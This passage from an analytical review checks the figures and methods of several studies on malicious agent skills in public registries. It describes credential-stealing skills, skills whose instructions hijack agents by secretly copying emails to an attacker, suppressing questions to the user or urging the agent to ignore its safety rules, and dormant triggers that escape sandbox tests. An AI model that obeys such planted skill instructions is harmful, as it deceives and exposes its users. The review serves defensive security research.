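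The severity counts do not quite match the category counts either. Every pattern under data exfiltration or prompt injection has medium or high severity. The snapshot has 4,133 skills with data exfiltration, and 58% of the 209 with prompt injection, about 121, do not also have data exfiltration. At least 4,254 skills should have medium or high severity, but the table lists only 4,141, so the severity counts cannot follow from the published rules and category counts alone.

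The team also ran 25 skills in isolated containers while recording network traffic and file access. They chose skills with high severity, a confidence of at least 0.85 and clear signs of credential access or data transfer. Eighteen of them (72%) behaved as SkillScan had predicted. Four gave inconclusive results, and three were false positives, all legitimate security tools.

Liu, Wang and colleagues describe the behaviour of the 18 as "malicious" in one place and "exploitable" in another. But the behaviour they list as confirmation is successful credential reads and connections to the domains that SkillScan had flagged. The cloud backup skill would do both every time it uploaded an archive. The test shows that the suspicious code usually runs, which is useful because some matches are only examples in documentation. It does not show that 72% of these skills attacked anyone, and the selection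 was too narrow to support conclusions about the other 8,101 flagged skills. The team also write in their ethics section that they did not execute potentially malicious skills, which contradicts their account of the pilot. Perhaps they added the pilot later and forgot to update that section.

### Security tools that are dangerous by design

Some skills help security professionals test their own systems. A penetration-testing skill, for example, may search a computer for exposed passwords as part of a test. SkillScan cannot distinguish this from theft based on the operation itself.

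The sample of 1,218 skills included 89 for security testing. SkillScan flagged 60 of these, or 67.4%, the highest rate of any type of skill. The team reviewed all 60 by hand and judged 41 to be legitimate tools. They found signs of a real problem, such as hidden data transfer or a deceptive description, in the other 19. Counting only those 19, they reported an adjusted rate of 21.4% (19 of 89).

This adjustment changes the ranking of skill types. Liu, Wang and colleagues describe the adjusted rate for security skills, 21.4%, as still above the ecosystem average, but it is below both the 26.1% for the snapshot and the 38.7% for this sample. They also conclude that security skills are 3.5 times as likely to be vulnerable as documentation skills, but this compares the unadjusted 67.4% with 19.4%. After the adjustment, the ratio is 1.1.

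It is also unfair to compare the adjusted rate with the unadjusted rates for other types. SkillScan flagged 54.5% of system administration skills, many of which need administrator rights for ordinary work, and 48.3% of skills that connect to external services, which have to send data to those services. A similar review might have cleared many of these skills too.

Security tools are too rare to explain much of the overall result. The team estimates that excluding them lowers the 26.1% to 24.8%. They matter more when someone looks for malware among the most severe alerts, because legitimate security tools share many features with malware. Exempting them would be a mistake, though, since an attacker could describe a credential stealer as a security tool.

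### Skills with scripts, and a table that cannot describe one dataset

The team expresses the gap between skills with scripts (40.6% flagged) and those without (24.2%) as an odds ratio. The odds of a flag are the flagged share divided by the unflagged share, so:

(0.406 / 0.594) / (0.242 / 0.758) = 2.14

This is close to the published odds ratio of 2.12, and the published rates are rounded. Liu, Wang and colleagues write that skills with scripts are 2.12 times more likely to be vulnerable, but this treats a ratio of odds as a ratio of probabilities. The ratio of probabilities is 40.6 / 24.2, or about 1.7.

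Scripts add risk, but part of the difference may come from the scanner. Many of the 14 patterns concern code, so the regular expressions have more to match in a skill with more code. The team similarly notes that complex skills may contain more security-relevant code.

They list scripts alongside three other factors, in a table labelled as covering all 31,132 skills:

| Factor | Flagged with the factor | Flagged without it | Odds ratio |
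| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Has scripts | 40.6% | 24.2% | 2.12 |
| More than 500 lines | 44.5% | 27.3% | 2.14 |
| At least 5 external dependencies | 47.9% | 36.8% | 1.58 |
| A commit in the last 90 days | 41.4% | 43.7% | 0.91 |

If a factor divides a dataset into two groups, the overall rate must lie between the rates of the two groups. The row for scripts passes this test. With scripts in 11.5% of skills, as the study reports, the overall rate would be:

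0.115 × 40.6% + 0.885 × 24.2% = 26.1%

The calculation works, although the 11.5%, as noted earlier, comes from a count of distinct scripts.

In the other three rows, both rates exceed 26.1%, so the rows can't come from dividing the full snapshot into two groups. The rows for length and dependencies could come from the sample of 1,218 skills, whose overall rate was 38.7%. For length, though, about two-thirds of the sample would have to exceed 500 lines, and the average skill in the snapshot had 287. The row for recent commits can't come from that sample either, because both of its rates are above 38.7%. It must describe another group, perhaps the skills for which the team had suitable repository data.

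Liu, Wang and colleagues conclude from that row that a recently updated skill is no safer than a neglected one. But skills had existed for less than 90 days when the team crawled the registries in December, so a repository containing one could hardly have gone 90 days without a commit. It is unclear which skills they classed as neglected.

The basic result for scripts still holds despite these errors, but the other rates, such as the 47.9% for skills with many dependencies, do not describe public skills in general. Other researchers could answer most of these questions with the annotated dataset that the team said it was releasing, but Holzbauer and colleagues looked for it and could not find it.

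### A survey that rated 9% of skills "critical"

A survey of 40,285 skills from skills.sh produced another figure that people can easily mistake for a malware rate. Ling, Zhong and Huang (2026), in *Agent Skills: A Data-Driven Analysis of Claude Skills*, collected the skills up to 5 February 2026 and asked a language model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, to assign each one to a risk level:

| Level | What the skill can do | Share |
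| --- | --- | --- |
| L0, safe | Read public or non-sensitive information | 54% |
| L1, privacy risk | Read private data without changing anything | 5% |
| L2, moderate risk | Make limited and mostly reversible changes, such as adding a calendar event | 30% |
| L3, critical risk | Move money, destroy data, change system settings or logins, or run arbitrary code | 9% |

These levels describe what a skill could do in the worst case. The model was prompted to assume the worst possible outcome and assign the highest level that applied, so a skill could count as critical without having a flaw or a malicious author. One skill was rated L3 because it manages travel reservations and can upgrade flights, and another because it can delete a project and all its issues. Holzbauer and colleagues therefore describe the survey inaccurately when they cite it as finding critical flaws in 9% of skills.

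The method could rate a skill's risk too low or too high. The model read each skill's name, description and SKILL.md, but not its scripts, so a skill with harmless instructions and a malicious script could receive the lowest rating. The prompt also lists running Python code as an example of a critical operation, so the harmless notes-backup skill might be rated critical because its instructions tell the agent to run backup.py. Ling, Zhong and Huang do not report comparing the model's ratings with human judgement, so the size of either error is unknown.

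The ratings are more useful to an organisation deciding which skills should run in a sandbox or ask for confirmation before they act, and they would be useful for this even if every author were honest. Among software engineering skills, 14% were at L3, often because they run commands or manage servers. Three-quarters of content creation skills were at L0, since they mostly produce drafts or media files.

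## Establishing intent by running the skills: from 98,380 skills to 157 confirmed malicious

One way to learn whether a skill's author meant to steal a key is to run the skill with a fake key and watch where the key goes. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild*, a version of the study introduced earlier as *Do Not Mention This to the User*, did this with skills from their January 2026 crawl:

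| Stage | skills.rest | skillsmp.com | Total | Share of snapshot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collected | 25,187 | 73,193 | 98,380 | 100% |
| Matched a risky pattern | 814 | 3,473 | 4,287 | 4.4% |
| Did something suspicious when run | not given | not given | 762 | 0.8% |
| Confirmed malicious | 21 | 136 | 157 | 0.16% |

### Which skills the team ran

The team first searched all the skills for 14 patterns, similar to those in the survey that flagged 26.1%. It checked the scripts with regular expressions. For SKILL.md, it also used the language model GPT-5.2 to look for attempts to override the user's instructions, hidden commands and wording that pushes an agent towards unsafe actions. Any skill with a match became a candidate.

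This step selected surprisingly few candidates, 4.4% of the skills, compared with 41% in the December survey, which used similar patterns. Yet the patterns that Liu, Chen and colleagues publish are broad. One matches any HTML comment, and another matches Python code that sends a request to almost any web address. They describe these patterns as simplified, so the working versions may have been much stricter, or the team may have applied another filter that it does not mention. The team ran only a small number of the other 94,093 skills, for a later accuracy test, so it had little chance of finding any attack that this step missed.

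### What happened in the container

The team put each candidate in a Docker container, an isolated environment that behaves much like a separate Linux machine, and planted fake API keys and login keys inside it. Monitoring programs recorded network traffic, file changes and system calls (the requests a program makes to the operating system).

The team started the skills through their documented entry points and also had GPT-5.2 write three inputs for each: a typical request, an unusual one and a hostile one. Each skill ran three to five times with different inputs, under a 60-second time limit. It went on to human review if it did at least one of these things:

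- sent a planted credential to an outside address
- contacted a domain that its documentation did not mention, or sent data unexpectedly
- decoded concealed code that revealed hidden functions
- used administrator rights unexpectedly.

The fake keys may not have worked on every skill that steals credentials. According to an appendix, their names start with AWS, API, SECRET or TOKEN. But the team also reports that malicious skills looked for ANTHROPIC_AUTH_TOKEN and GITHUB_TOKEN, and neither name starts with any of those words. If the team planted only keys that fit its list, a skill that looked only for one of those two tokens would have found nothing to steal.

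The team also took the sensible precaution of not forwarding traffic to attackers' servers. As a result, a skill that tried to download and run a malicious program probably never received it, so the logs could record the attempt but not what the program would have done.

### How reviewers separated theft from ordinary use

None of the four criteria proves intent. For example, the cloud backup skill from earlier would meet the first criterion just by logging in to its storage provider with a planted key.

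Two members of the team therefore independently reviewed all 762 skills. They read the logs and the code, compared what each skill did with what its documentation described, and judged it malicious or benign. They also rated their confidence as 1 (uncertain), 2 (probable) or 3 (definite). A skill counted as confirmed only if both reviewers judged it malicious with a confidence of at least 2. Under this rule, the backup skill should not be confirmed as malicious if its documentation explains that archives go to the storage company.

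One of the confirmed skills, Flow Nexus, is advertised as a workflow automation tool. It searches the folders that hold login keys and Amazon cloud credentials, collects secrets from environment variables and sends them to a fixed address disguised as an analytics service. The disguise suggests intent, because an author who collected too much data through carelessness would have no reason to hide where it goes.

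The reviewers did not confirm the other 605 skills as malicious. Most were legitimate tools, such as penetration-testing utilities, credential managers and development diagnostics. The team does not name any of them, but a penetration-testing utility that searches for exposed keys would find the planted ones and might contact an outside service to check whether they work. In the logs, this could look much like Flow Nexus. The main difference is that the tool's documentation discloses the search.

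The team reports that the two reviewers agreed on 94.5% of skills, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89, and disagreed on nine. These figures cannot all describe the 762 skills, because 94.5% agreement would leave about 42 disagreements. They would fit about 164 skills, roughly half of them malicious, so the team may have measured agreement on a smaller set. If the 94.5% did apply to all 762, kappa would be about 0.83, which is still high. However, the two reviewers had also written the detection patterns, so their agreement is weak evidence that outsiders would reach the same verdicts.

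### Undocumented behaviour as evidence of intent

The team calls a capability a "shadow feature" if a reader could not infer it from the skill's public documentation. Both reviewers had to judge it to be one independently, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.83. Of the 157 confirmed malicious skills, 115 (73.2%) had shadow features. Undocumented network addresses made up 47.2% of these features, and behaviour that starts only under certain conditions another 18.4%. The rest included obfuscated code, instructions hidden in comments, and silent changes to files.

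Such features are evidence of intent because carelessness usually makes an advertised function faulty rather than adding an undocumented one. A backup skill that stores archives in a publicly readable folder may have a bug, but a bug is a poor explanation if the skill also sends the user's passwords to an undocumented address.

But incomplete or inaccurate documentation is evidently common in harmless skills too. Yang and colleagues examined 2,790 findings that had led scanners to block harmless skills. In 345 of them, the scanner had reported a mismatch between what the skill declared and what it did, and 43% of those mismatches were real. Many concerned exaggerated functions or overly broad permissions, which are less suspicious than a hidden network address.

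Liu, Chen and colleagues write that shadow features are negligible among vulnerable but benign skills, but they give no count. The 605 skills that their reviewers did not confirm as malicious would have been a natural comparison group. They also give no such comparison for another proposed sign of intent, the combination of credential harvesting and external transmission. They found it in 58 of the 157 malicious skills, but the legitimate cloud backup skill also does both.

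The abstract also reports that shadow features appear in 0% of basic attacks and 100% of advanced ones. This is true by definition, because the team counts an attack as basic only if it has no shadow features and as advanced only if it has some.

### What the malicious skills do

The reviewers labelled 632 vulnerabilities in the 157 skills, or about four per skill. The most common were commands to download and run an outside script (159), wording that manipulates the agent's decisions (119), credential harvesting (112) and sending data to outside servers (86).

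Of the 632 vulnerabilities, 532 (84.2%) were in SKILL.md. Only 8.5% were in executable files, and the rest were in configuration files and elsewhere. A scanner that checks only scripts would miss most of them. SKILL.md can contain commands as well as prose, so the team's conclusion that scanners need to analyse natural language is only partly right. Instruction-based attacks account for 209 of the vulnerabilities, so at least 323 of the 532 in SKILL.md were of other kinds, such as commands that download and run a script. A simple text search that covers SKILL.md can find many of those.

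The team identified two types of attacker, based on whether a skill downloads and runs an outside script and whether it overrides the agent's instructions:

| | Overrides instructions | Does not override instructions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs an outside script | 8 | 110 ("data thieves") |
| Does not run an outside script | 16 ("agent hijackers") | 23 |

Only 8 skills use both techniques, compared with about 18 expected if the two were unrelated. Data thieves mostly collect credentials and send them away. Agent hijackers try to control what the agent does and what it tells the user. For example, Email Skill tells the agent to blind-copy an attacker's address on messages without asking or telling the user. Another skill, Slack Bridge, forbids the agent from using its tool for asking the user questions.

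One publisher, which the team calls smp_170, produced 85 of the 157 malicious skills (54.1%), each impersonating a different brand. The skills share 26 identical lines, including an assurance that credentials "are never transmitted". They install software by downloading and running a script from a server that the team attributes to the attacker. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a collection of skills for testing scanners, puts the number of these skills at 86 and names Spotify, DocuSign and LinkedIn among the brands.

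This publisher accounts for most of the data thieves. Of its 85 skills, 83 combine credential harvesting with running an outside script, compared with 5 of the other 72 malicious skills. Without this publisher, the division into two types is much less clear. If none of its skills overrides instructions, 11 or 12 of the other 72 would be expected to use both techniques by chance, which is not far from the actual 8.

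### How many of the 157 are really malicious?

Liu, Chen and colleagues report a precision of 99.6% on a test set of 300 skills, half of them malicious. This result mainly shows that the method can reproduce its own earlier classifications. The 150 malicious skills came from the 157 that the method had already confirmed, and the 150 benign skills came from those that had matched no pattern in the first step. The test set included no difficult cases, such as the security tools that reviewers had cleared.

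The precision figure also conflicts with the reported errors. The team divided the 300 skills into five groups of 60 and found an average of 0.6 false positives per group. With 30 malicious skills in each group, precision could be at most:

30 / (30 + 0.6) = 98.0%

The published 99.6% would be correct if there were 0.6 false positives in total for the 150 malicious skills, so the team may have mistaken the average per group for the total.

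Even 98% would not carry over to a registry, where malicious skills are rare. An average of 0.6 errors among 30 benign skills is a false positive rate of 2%. At that rate, the other 98,000 or so skills in the snapshot would produce nearly 2,000 false positives. The method confirmed only 157 skills, so its false positive rate on the snapshot must be far lower, but an unknown number of the 157 could still be false positives.

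Yang and colleagues provide a better test, because they obtained all 157 skills from the team and reviewed them again. They upheld 95 as malicious and judged 34 benign and 28 risky or suspicious. By their standard, the original study's precision was about 61%, or 78% if risky or suspicious skills also count as malicious. Their verdicts are not necessarily more accurate than the original ones, because they do not mention having the container logs, and a skill that had sent out a planted key might look merely suspicious to someone with only its files.

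Most of the 95 upheld skills may also be near-copies of one another. Only 72 of the 157 came from publishers other than smp_170, so at least 23 of the 95 must be among its 85 brand impersonations. Those 85 were built from one template, so reviewers who accepted 23 of them would probably have accepted nearly all of them. That would leave only about 10 upheld skills from other publishers. Yang and colleagues do not publish this breakdown, but one of their scanner tests is consistent with it. The same scanner caught 9 of the 95 with one language model and 69 with another, which could happen if most of the skills were near-copies that a model tends to judge alike.

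Some of the published examples may have innocent explanations. The Lark Agent skill includes a configuration file containing API credentials, which connect anyone who installs the skill to someone else's workspace. The team treats this as an attack, but an author who forgot to remove their own credentials could have produced the same file. Another skill instructs the agent to enter a particular email address and password into a login form. The team describes this as account takeover, but the short excerpt could also come from instructions for checking a website with a test account.

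Liu, Chen and colleagues also cite the registries' response as validation. The registries removed 147 of the skills within 30 days of the team's report, and all 157 were later removed or delisted. The team argues that the maintainers decided independently and could consult user reports and download logs. But the maintainers were responding to the team's own accusations, and a registry loses little by dropping a listing that security researchers call malicious. The removed skills include the 34 that Yang and colleagues judged benign, so removal is weak evidence that a label is correct.

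### Did an agent read the instructions?

An instruction in SKILL.md has no effect until an agent reads and acts on it. Liu, Chen and colleagues list Python, Node.js and monitoring software in their containers but do not describe an agent. GPT-5.2 read SKILL.md during the first search and wrote inputs for the runs, but neither task required it to follow the skill's instructions.

Without an agent, the team could still run a skill's scripts and any commands written out in SKILL.md. But it could not have seen Email Skill add a blind copy, because nothing in the container would have written an email. The problem is greatest for the 16 agent hijackers, which the team says rely entirely on the agent's tendency to follow instructions. These skills must have met one of the four criteria in some other way to reach the reviewers, unless the team used an agent without reporting it.

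The study therefore probably confirmed the agent hijackers mainly by reading their text rather than by observing harm. Text can be convincing evidence, as when a skill instructs the agent to secretly copy a user's emails to a stranger. Other skills that attack only through instructions may have done nothing suspicious in the container and never reached a reviewer, so the 10.2% share of agent hijackers may be too low.

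For MalSkillBench, Guo and colleagues had a language model write malicious skills, each with a list of the effects it should produce. They installed each skill in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, inside a Docker container. They then gave the agent an ordinary request that matched the skill's advertised purpose and recorded, for up to 360 seconds, the system calls made by the agent and every program it started.

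A skill passed if the recording contained an expected effect, such as a connection to a listed domain, or if a second language model judged, with a confidence of at least 0.7, that the expected behaviour had occurred. For attacks made only of instructions, a refusal by the agent also counted as a pass. Counting refusals is reasonable when the aim is to label malicious text, but it means some of the verified skills did no harm when the agent ran them.

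Of 3,757 skills written to be malicious, 3,214 passed. The pass rate was 94.5% for attacks in code and 75.8% for attacks through instructions, falling to 62.5% when the instructions were concealed, for example in comments or invisible characters. These rates are fairly low, given that refusals counted as passes and the system could rewrite a failed skill up to three times. Some failures were probably badly written attacks, but an agent may also read a malicious instruction without acting on it, so an uneventful run is weak evidence that a skill's instructions are harmless.

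Guo and colleagues had an easier task than someone scanning a registry, because they knew what each generated skill was supposed to do. They also collected 703 malicious skills from public sources, but checked these by hand instead of running them.

*Runtime Skill Audit* (2026) describes a method for testing skills whose behaviour is not known in advance. It identifies the risky parts of a skill and creates files and tasks to exercise them. For a skill that organises files, for instance, it can place a credentials file called auth.json in the folder and ask the agent to tidy up. In one test, an attacker repeatedly rewrote 20 malicious skills to avoid detection. The method caught 19 or 20 of them in every round, while scanners that only read the skills' files largely failed after one or two rounds.

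### What the 157 leave out

To estimate how many attacks they had missed, Liu, Chen and colleagues reviewed a random sample of 413 of the 4,130 candidates that they had not confirmed. The counts below follow from their percentages:

| Category | Skills in sample | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dormant triggers | 385 | 93.2% |
| Legitimate security tools | 20 | 4.9% |
| Missed attacks | 8 | 1.9% |

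The eight missed attacks store something harmful in one session and run it in a later one, so testing a single session cannot reveal them. They represent about 78 skills when scaled up to all 4,130 candidates. Adding these to the 157 confirmed malicious skills gives 235, or about 0.24% of the snapshot. Because this estimate depends on only eight cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 0.3%.

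The dormant triggers could change the result far more. The team uses this term for code that waits for a condition the 60-second runs did not meet, such as a 24-hour delay or the hostname of a production server. If every skill with such a trigger is malicious, the candidates include about 3,850 more malicious skills, which would bring the total to about 4,085, or roughly 4% of the snapshot.

Readers cannot tell from the paper which figure is closer to the truth. In an appendix, the team calls the 385 skills "dormant malware" but then describes them as potential threats it cannot confirm. The team does not publish examples from this group or explain what the code would do once triggered. Legitimate software can also wait for certain conditions, such as a deployment script that runs only on a production server or a backup script that runs only at night.

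The three categories also don't cover harmless skills that matched a pattern because they read an API key. Such skills should be common among the candidates, so the reviewers may have put many of them in the dormant group.

The team's description of the 605 suspicious but unconfirmed skills casts further doubt on the 93.2% figure. The team describes most of them as benign tools and says a smaller group contains dormant or incomplete code. These 605 are among the 4,130 skills from which the sample was drawn. If more than half of them were benign, practically all of the other 3,525 would need a dormant trigger for the overall share to reach 93.2%. That is hard to believe, because those skills matched broad patterns and then did nothing suspicious in the container.

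For these reasons, 0.24% seems the more plausible of the two figures, but some dormant triggers are surely real attacks. One confirmed skill, Stealth Ops, downloads a second program only if it has administrator rights, is on a production server and is running outside office hours. To find out how common such skills are, someone would have to rerun the 385 under the conditions their code checks for.

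Other researchers treat these cases as undecided. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) does not count an agent's refusal, an unmet condition or an incomplete run as evidence that a skill is harmless. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) takes a similar position because a single attempt in a sandbox may not exercise everything a skill can do.

All these estimates also leave out any malware among the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern. The team did not sample these for missed attacks. It reviewed and ran some of them to assemble the 150 benign skills for its precision test, but it replaced 12 on which the reviewers disagreed, so the final 150 are weak evidence of how many unflagged skills are malicious. Even if 150 skills were chosen at random and none were malicious, the 95% confidence limit on the rate would be about 2%, or almost 1,900 skills. To show that fewer than one in a thousand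 is malicious, reviewers would have to check about 3,000 at random and find none.

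## Establishing intent by human review of flagged skills

Running skills with planted keys, as Liu, Chen and colleagues did, requires a monitored container and several runs per skill. Using a detector to narrow the collection to a few hundred skills and having people read those takes less work. Wang and colleagues used their detector, MalSkills, to narrow 150,108 skills from seven registries to 620. At ten minutes per skill, one person would need about 25,000 hours to read the whole collection, but only about 100 hours to read the 620.

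Two other teams used the same approach. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) describes a detector called Locate-and-Judge, which the team ran on about 135,000 skills. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues at the security company Snyk, 2026) reports a February scan of a much smaller collection.

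| | Wang and colleagues | Etteib and colleagues | Beurer-Kellner and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detector | Graph of sensitive operations, judged by a language model | Small model selects passages, larger model judges them | Fixed rules and several language models |
| Skills scanned | 150,108 | 134,934 | 3,984 |
| Flagged | 620 | 359 | 534 with a critical issue, 1,467 with any issue |
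| Reviewed | 620 | 359 | Some of those flagged |
| Review rule | Two reviewers, with a third to settle disagreements | Two reviewers, then discussion | Manual confirmation, no rule described |
| Confirmed malicious | 400 | 131 | 76 |
| Share of collection | 0.27% | 0.10% | 1.9% |

The confirmed shares differ by a factor of about 20, even though people read the skills in all three studies.

### Following stolen credentials across three files

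MalSkills targets attacks like the "diagnostic bundle" skill described earlier, which splits the theft of cloud credentials across three files. The detector first collects sensitive operations, such as reading a file, running a command or sending data. It uses 2,665 rules to find them in code, and a language model to find those described in prose or hidden behind unfamiliar libraries. The detector prompts this model to report evidence rather than give a verdict.

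MalSkills then works out what each operation acts on and links operations that handle the same data. For the diagnostic skill, the important links are, in simplified form:

```
config.yaml   copy ~/.aws/credentials into the bundle
                  |
post.js       read the bundle into the upload
                  |
post.js       send the upload to a remote server
```

Without the links, a scanner would find only a file copy and an upload, both common in harmless skills. When a link isn't explicit in the code, a language model can infer it, for instance by recognising that a variable named `token` and the phrase "API key" in SKILL.md refer to the same secret.

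In the last stage, MalSkills compares the graph with known attack patterns, and a language model judges the linked operations in context. This judgement is needed because the harmless cloud backup skill also has a complete chain of operations from a secret to a server. In a test on 100 malicious and 100 harmless skills, MalSkills wrongly flagged 5 of the harmless ones. When Wang and colleagues used only the patterns in the last stage, it wrongly flagged 49.

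Two authors, with four and two years of security experience, independently read all 620 skills that MalSkills flagged in the registries. A third, with seven years, settled their disagreements. They confirmed 400 as malicious, a precision of 65%, compared with 95% on the test set. Precision usually falls when malicious skills are rare, but it also varied by registry. The reviewers confirmed 230 of 252 flagged skills from ClawHub (91%) and 170 of 368 from the other six registries (46%).

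The test set is also a poor guide to the large scan in its rate of false alarms. If MalSkills had wrongly flagged 5% of harmless skills in the registries, it would have raised about 7,500 false alarms, but the reviewers rejected only 220. The popular ClawHub skills in the test may look riskier than typical skills, or the team may have used stricter settings for the large scan. With stricter settings, MalSkills would probably also have missed more than the 8% of attacks it missed in the test.

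Some of the 220 rejected skills may be malicious. Many download and run an outside script or log in to a remote service, and Wang and colleagues write that judging such skills often requires examining the program that the script downloads. Their reviewers still labeled every skill malicious or not malicious, with no category for undecided cases.

Reading every file can also be impractical. Wang and colleagues retrieved 57 of the 157 skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues had confirmed, but left them out of the test set, partly because the repositories held more than 4,000 files on average, too many to audit by hand.

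### The denominator behind Locate-and-Judge's 83% precision

Locate-and-Judge relies on attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs some parts of a text more heavily than others. Etteib and colleagues reason that a model must attend to an injected instruction in order to follow it. A small model can therefore help locate the instruction even if it cannot classify it as malicious.

A program first splits the skill into passages, such as paragraphs, list items and code blocks. A small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, then reads the skill with a prompt to understand its operational instructions. The detector records how much attention the tokens at the end of the prompt give to each token of the skill, and adds up the results for each passage:

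A(i) = average attention to token i, over the last four layers, all their attention heads and all end-of-prompt tokens

score(passage) = sum of A(i) over the tokens in the passage

An attention head is one of several attention calculations that a layer performs in parallel. Because the score is a sum, a long passage can outrank a short one that attracts more attention per word.

The five passages with the highest scores go to a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which estimates the probability that each contains a malicious instruction. If any estimate exceeds a threshold, the detector flags the skill. The team chose a threshold that produced no false alarms on a calibration set, because people would have to read every flagged skill.

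The scan cost about $34 in model fees, compared with $76 for having the larger model read every skill in full. That saving is trivial next to the cost of having two people read 359 skills. A better reason to select passages is that it helped the larger model detect attacks buried in long documentation.

The two reviewers sorted the 359 skills as follows:

| Verdict | Skills |
| --- | --- |
| Malicious | 131 |
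| Offensive or dual-use tool | 80 |
| False alarm | 27 |
| Disputed | 121 |

Etteib and colleagues report a precision of 83%, but 131 of 359 is only 36%. They reach the higher figure by leaving out the disputed skills and the offensive tools. Other choices give very different results:

| Treatment of offensive tools and disputed skills | Calculation | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave out both | 131 / 158 | 83% |
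| Count offensive tools as malicious, leave out disputed skills | 211 / 238 | 89% |
| Count offensive tools as false alarms, leave out disputed skills | 131 / 238 | 55% |
| Count only the 131 as correct, out of all reviewed skills | 131 / 359 | 36% |

The 36% is the better figure for planning a review, because reviewers also have to read the disputed skills and offensive tools. The 83% covers only skills that reviewers could classify as malicious or a false alarm. If all 121 disputed skills were malicious and the offensive tools were not, precision would be 70%.

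Etteib and colleagues report that a third of the skills remained disputed, but also that the reviewers settled disagreements by discussion. The paper gives Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement, only as "κ = κ", presumably an unfilled placeholder.

Nor did Locate-and-Judge find all 131 malicious skills. The 359 include skills flagged when the larger model read the full text:

| | Malicious | False alarms |
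| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged by Locate-and-Judge only | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged by full-text reading only | 22 | 4 |
| Flagged by both | 59 | 3 |

Locate-and-Judge therefore found 109 of the malicious skills, and full-text reading found 81. Of the 22 that Locate-and-Judge missed, 13 were one-line installers, which the program had not separated from the surrounding text. The precision of Locate-and-Judge alone, calculated in the same way as the 83%, is still 83% (109 of 132), while that of full-text reading is 92% (81 of 88).

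### Snyk's 1,467 "malicious payloads"

Snyk (2026) scanned 3,984 skills and confirmed 76 malicious payloads. Its prompt injection detector flagged 2.6% of ClawHub skills. The headline of the blog post announcing the study misstates both results with the phrase "Prompt Injection in 36%, 1467 Malicious Payloads". The post's own table gives the figure of 76 and lists 1,467 as the number of skills with any security issue, which is 36.82% of those scanned.

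The "issues" that Snyk's scanner flags include ordinary capabilities, such as reading public web pages, where an attacker could plant instructions, and accessing a bank account or trading platform. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues state that financial access is not inherently malicious and that many skills that fetch outside content are benign by design. The 1,467 skills therefore have some kind of risk, and they are about 19 times as many as Snyk confirmed as malicious.

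The error has spread to academic work. In their introduction, Wang and colleagues cite Snyk as documenting 1,467 malicious payloads on ClawHub.

The blog post's figure for hardcoded secrets is also unreliable. It reports them in 10.9% of ClawHub skills, but the technical report gives 0.7% in its table and 34 skills, or about 0.9%, in its text. The 10.9% matches the rate for suspicious downloads, so someone may have copied it from the wrong row.

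A skill can be among the 534 with critical issues (13.4%) without being malware. The critical category covers prompt injection, malicious code and suspicious downloads, and downloading a program from an unfamiliar GitHub user can be enough to put a skill in it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues did not have time to review every flagged skill, so more than 76 of them may be malicious. They do not report how many they reviewed, so it is impossible to calculate precision. Dividing 76 by 534 gives 14%, but this counts every unreviewed skill as a false alarm.

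The study used a historical copy of ClawHub that included deleted skills. Only 8 of the 76 malicious skills were still available when Snyk published its results. The 1.9% above therefore describes the skills ClawHub had hosted up to 3 February, and a user browsing the site that week would have found a smaller share of the skills malicious.

### Offensive tools and unclear intent

Reviewers need to trace where a downloaded program comes from as well as where an API key is sent. *The Devil Wears Markdown* describes a detector that wrongly classified a skill called research-lookup as malicious because the skill uses an API key and its installation instructions involve downloading and running a script. The script is part of the vendor's documented setup, and the skill needs the key for its advertised function.

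Reviewers cannot always establish intent from a skill's files. Etteib and colleagues count as malicious a stock-analysis tool that sends all its requests through a proxy, an intermediate server that can read and alter unencrypted traffic. SKILL.md contains the proxy's address and password. The team concludes that this is a way to spy on users. It could be, but the skill's author may have published their own settings by mistake, as with the Lark Agent skill. The reviewers worked from text alone, so they had no record of what the proxy did with the traffic.

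*ClawdPwned*, an audit that classified 49 of 2,556 ClawHub skills as likely malicious, includes a similar case. Its abstract lists a skill called buy-anything that collects full credit card details and makes purchases on its own. A shopping agent needs some way to pay, so this description also fits a tool whose developer was reckless but honest. Sending the card details to someone unconnected with the purchase would be much stronger evidence of theft.

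The abstract also reports that 92.4% of malicious skills disclose sensitive information. This percentage cannot come from the 49 skills, since 45 of 49 is 91.8% and 46 of 49 is 93.9%.

Snyk counted one skill as confirmed malicious while noting that it takes "no malicious action per se". The skill adds hidden characters to everything the agent writes and tries to persuade the agent to ignore its safety rules. Hidden text is suspicious, but it might be a prank.

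Offensive security tools raise a different problem, because their developers may openly intend harm to someone other than the user. Etteib and colleagues put these tools in a separate category unless they attack the user or the agent. This is sensible, because a password-cracking skill that works as advertised does not act against the person who installed it. A company might still want to ban such tools, so reporting the 80 offensive tools separately is more useful than adding them to either total.

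The same team counts some skills as malicious even though they may not have been aimed at anyone. Of the 131, 49 have an obvious purpose, for example because "stealer" is in the title, and the team suspects that people published skills of this kind for testing. The team includes them because it defines a malicious skill as one that would harm the user, the user's environment or the agent's operation. Yang and colleagues define malice by intent, so they count even a failed attack as malicious.

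Such differences can change many labels. Yang and colleagues re-reviewed 193 distinct skills from the collection of real malicious skills that Guo and colleagues had checked by hand. They upheld the malicious label for 148 (77%), judged 19 benign and classified the other 26 as risky or suspicious. They upheld only 61% of the 157 labels from the container study. Both results come from one team, which may be unusually strict, but they suggest that a second review would change a substantial minority of "confirmed" labels.

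Comparing datasets reveals fewer conflicts. *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combined 13 public sources and found 34 skills that one source labelled malicious and another harmless, although the text was the same apart from formatting. Only three of these were in its main pool of harmless skills, which required fairly strong evidence. Most of the others were probably labelled harmless on weaker evidence, such as a scanner finding nothing, so few of the 34 are likely to be disagreements between careful reviewers. The count is also a poor measure of how often reviewers would disagree because datasets can conflict only on skills they share.

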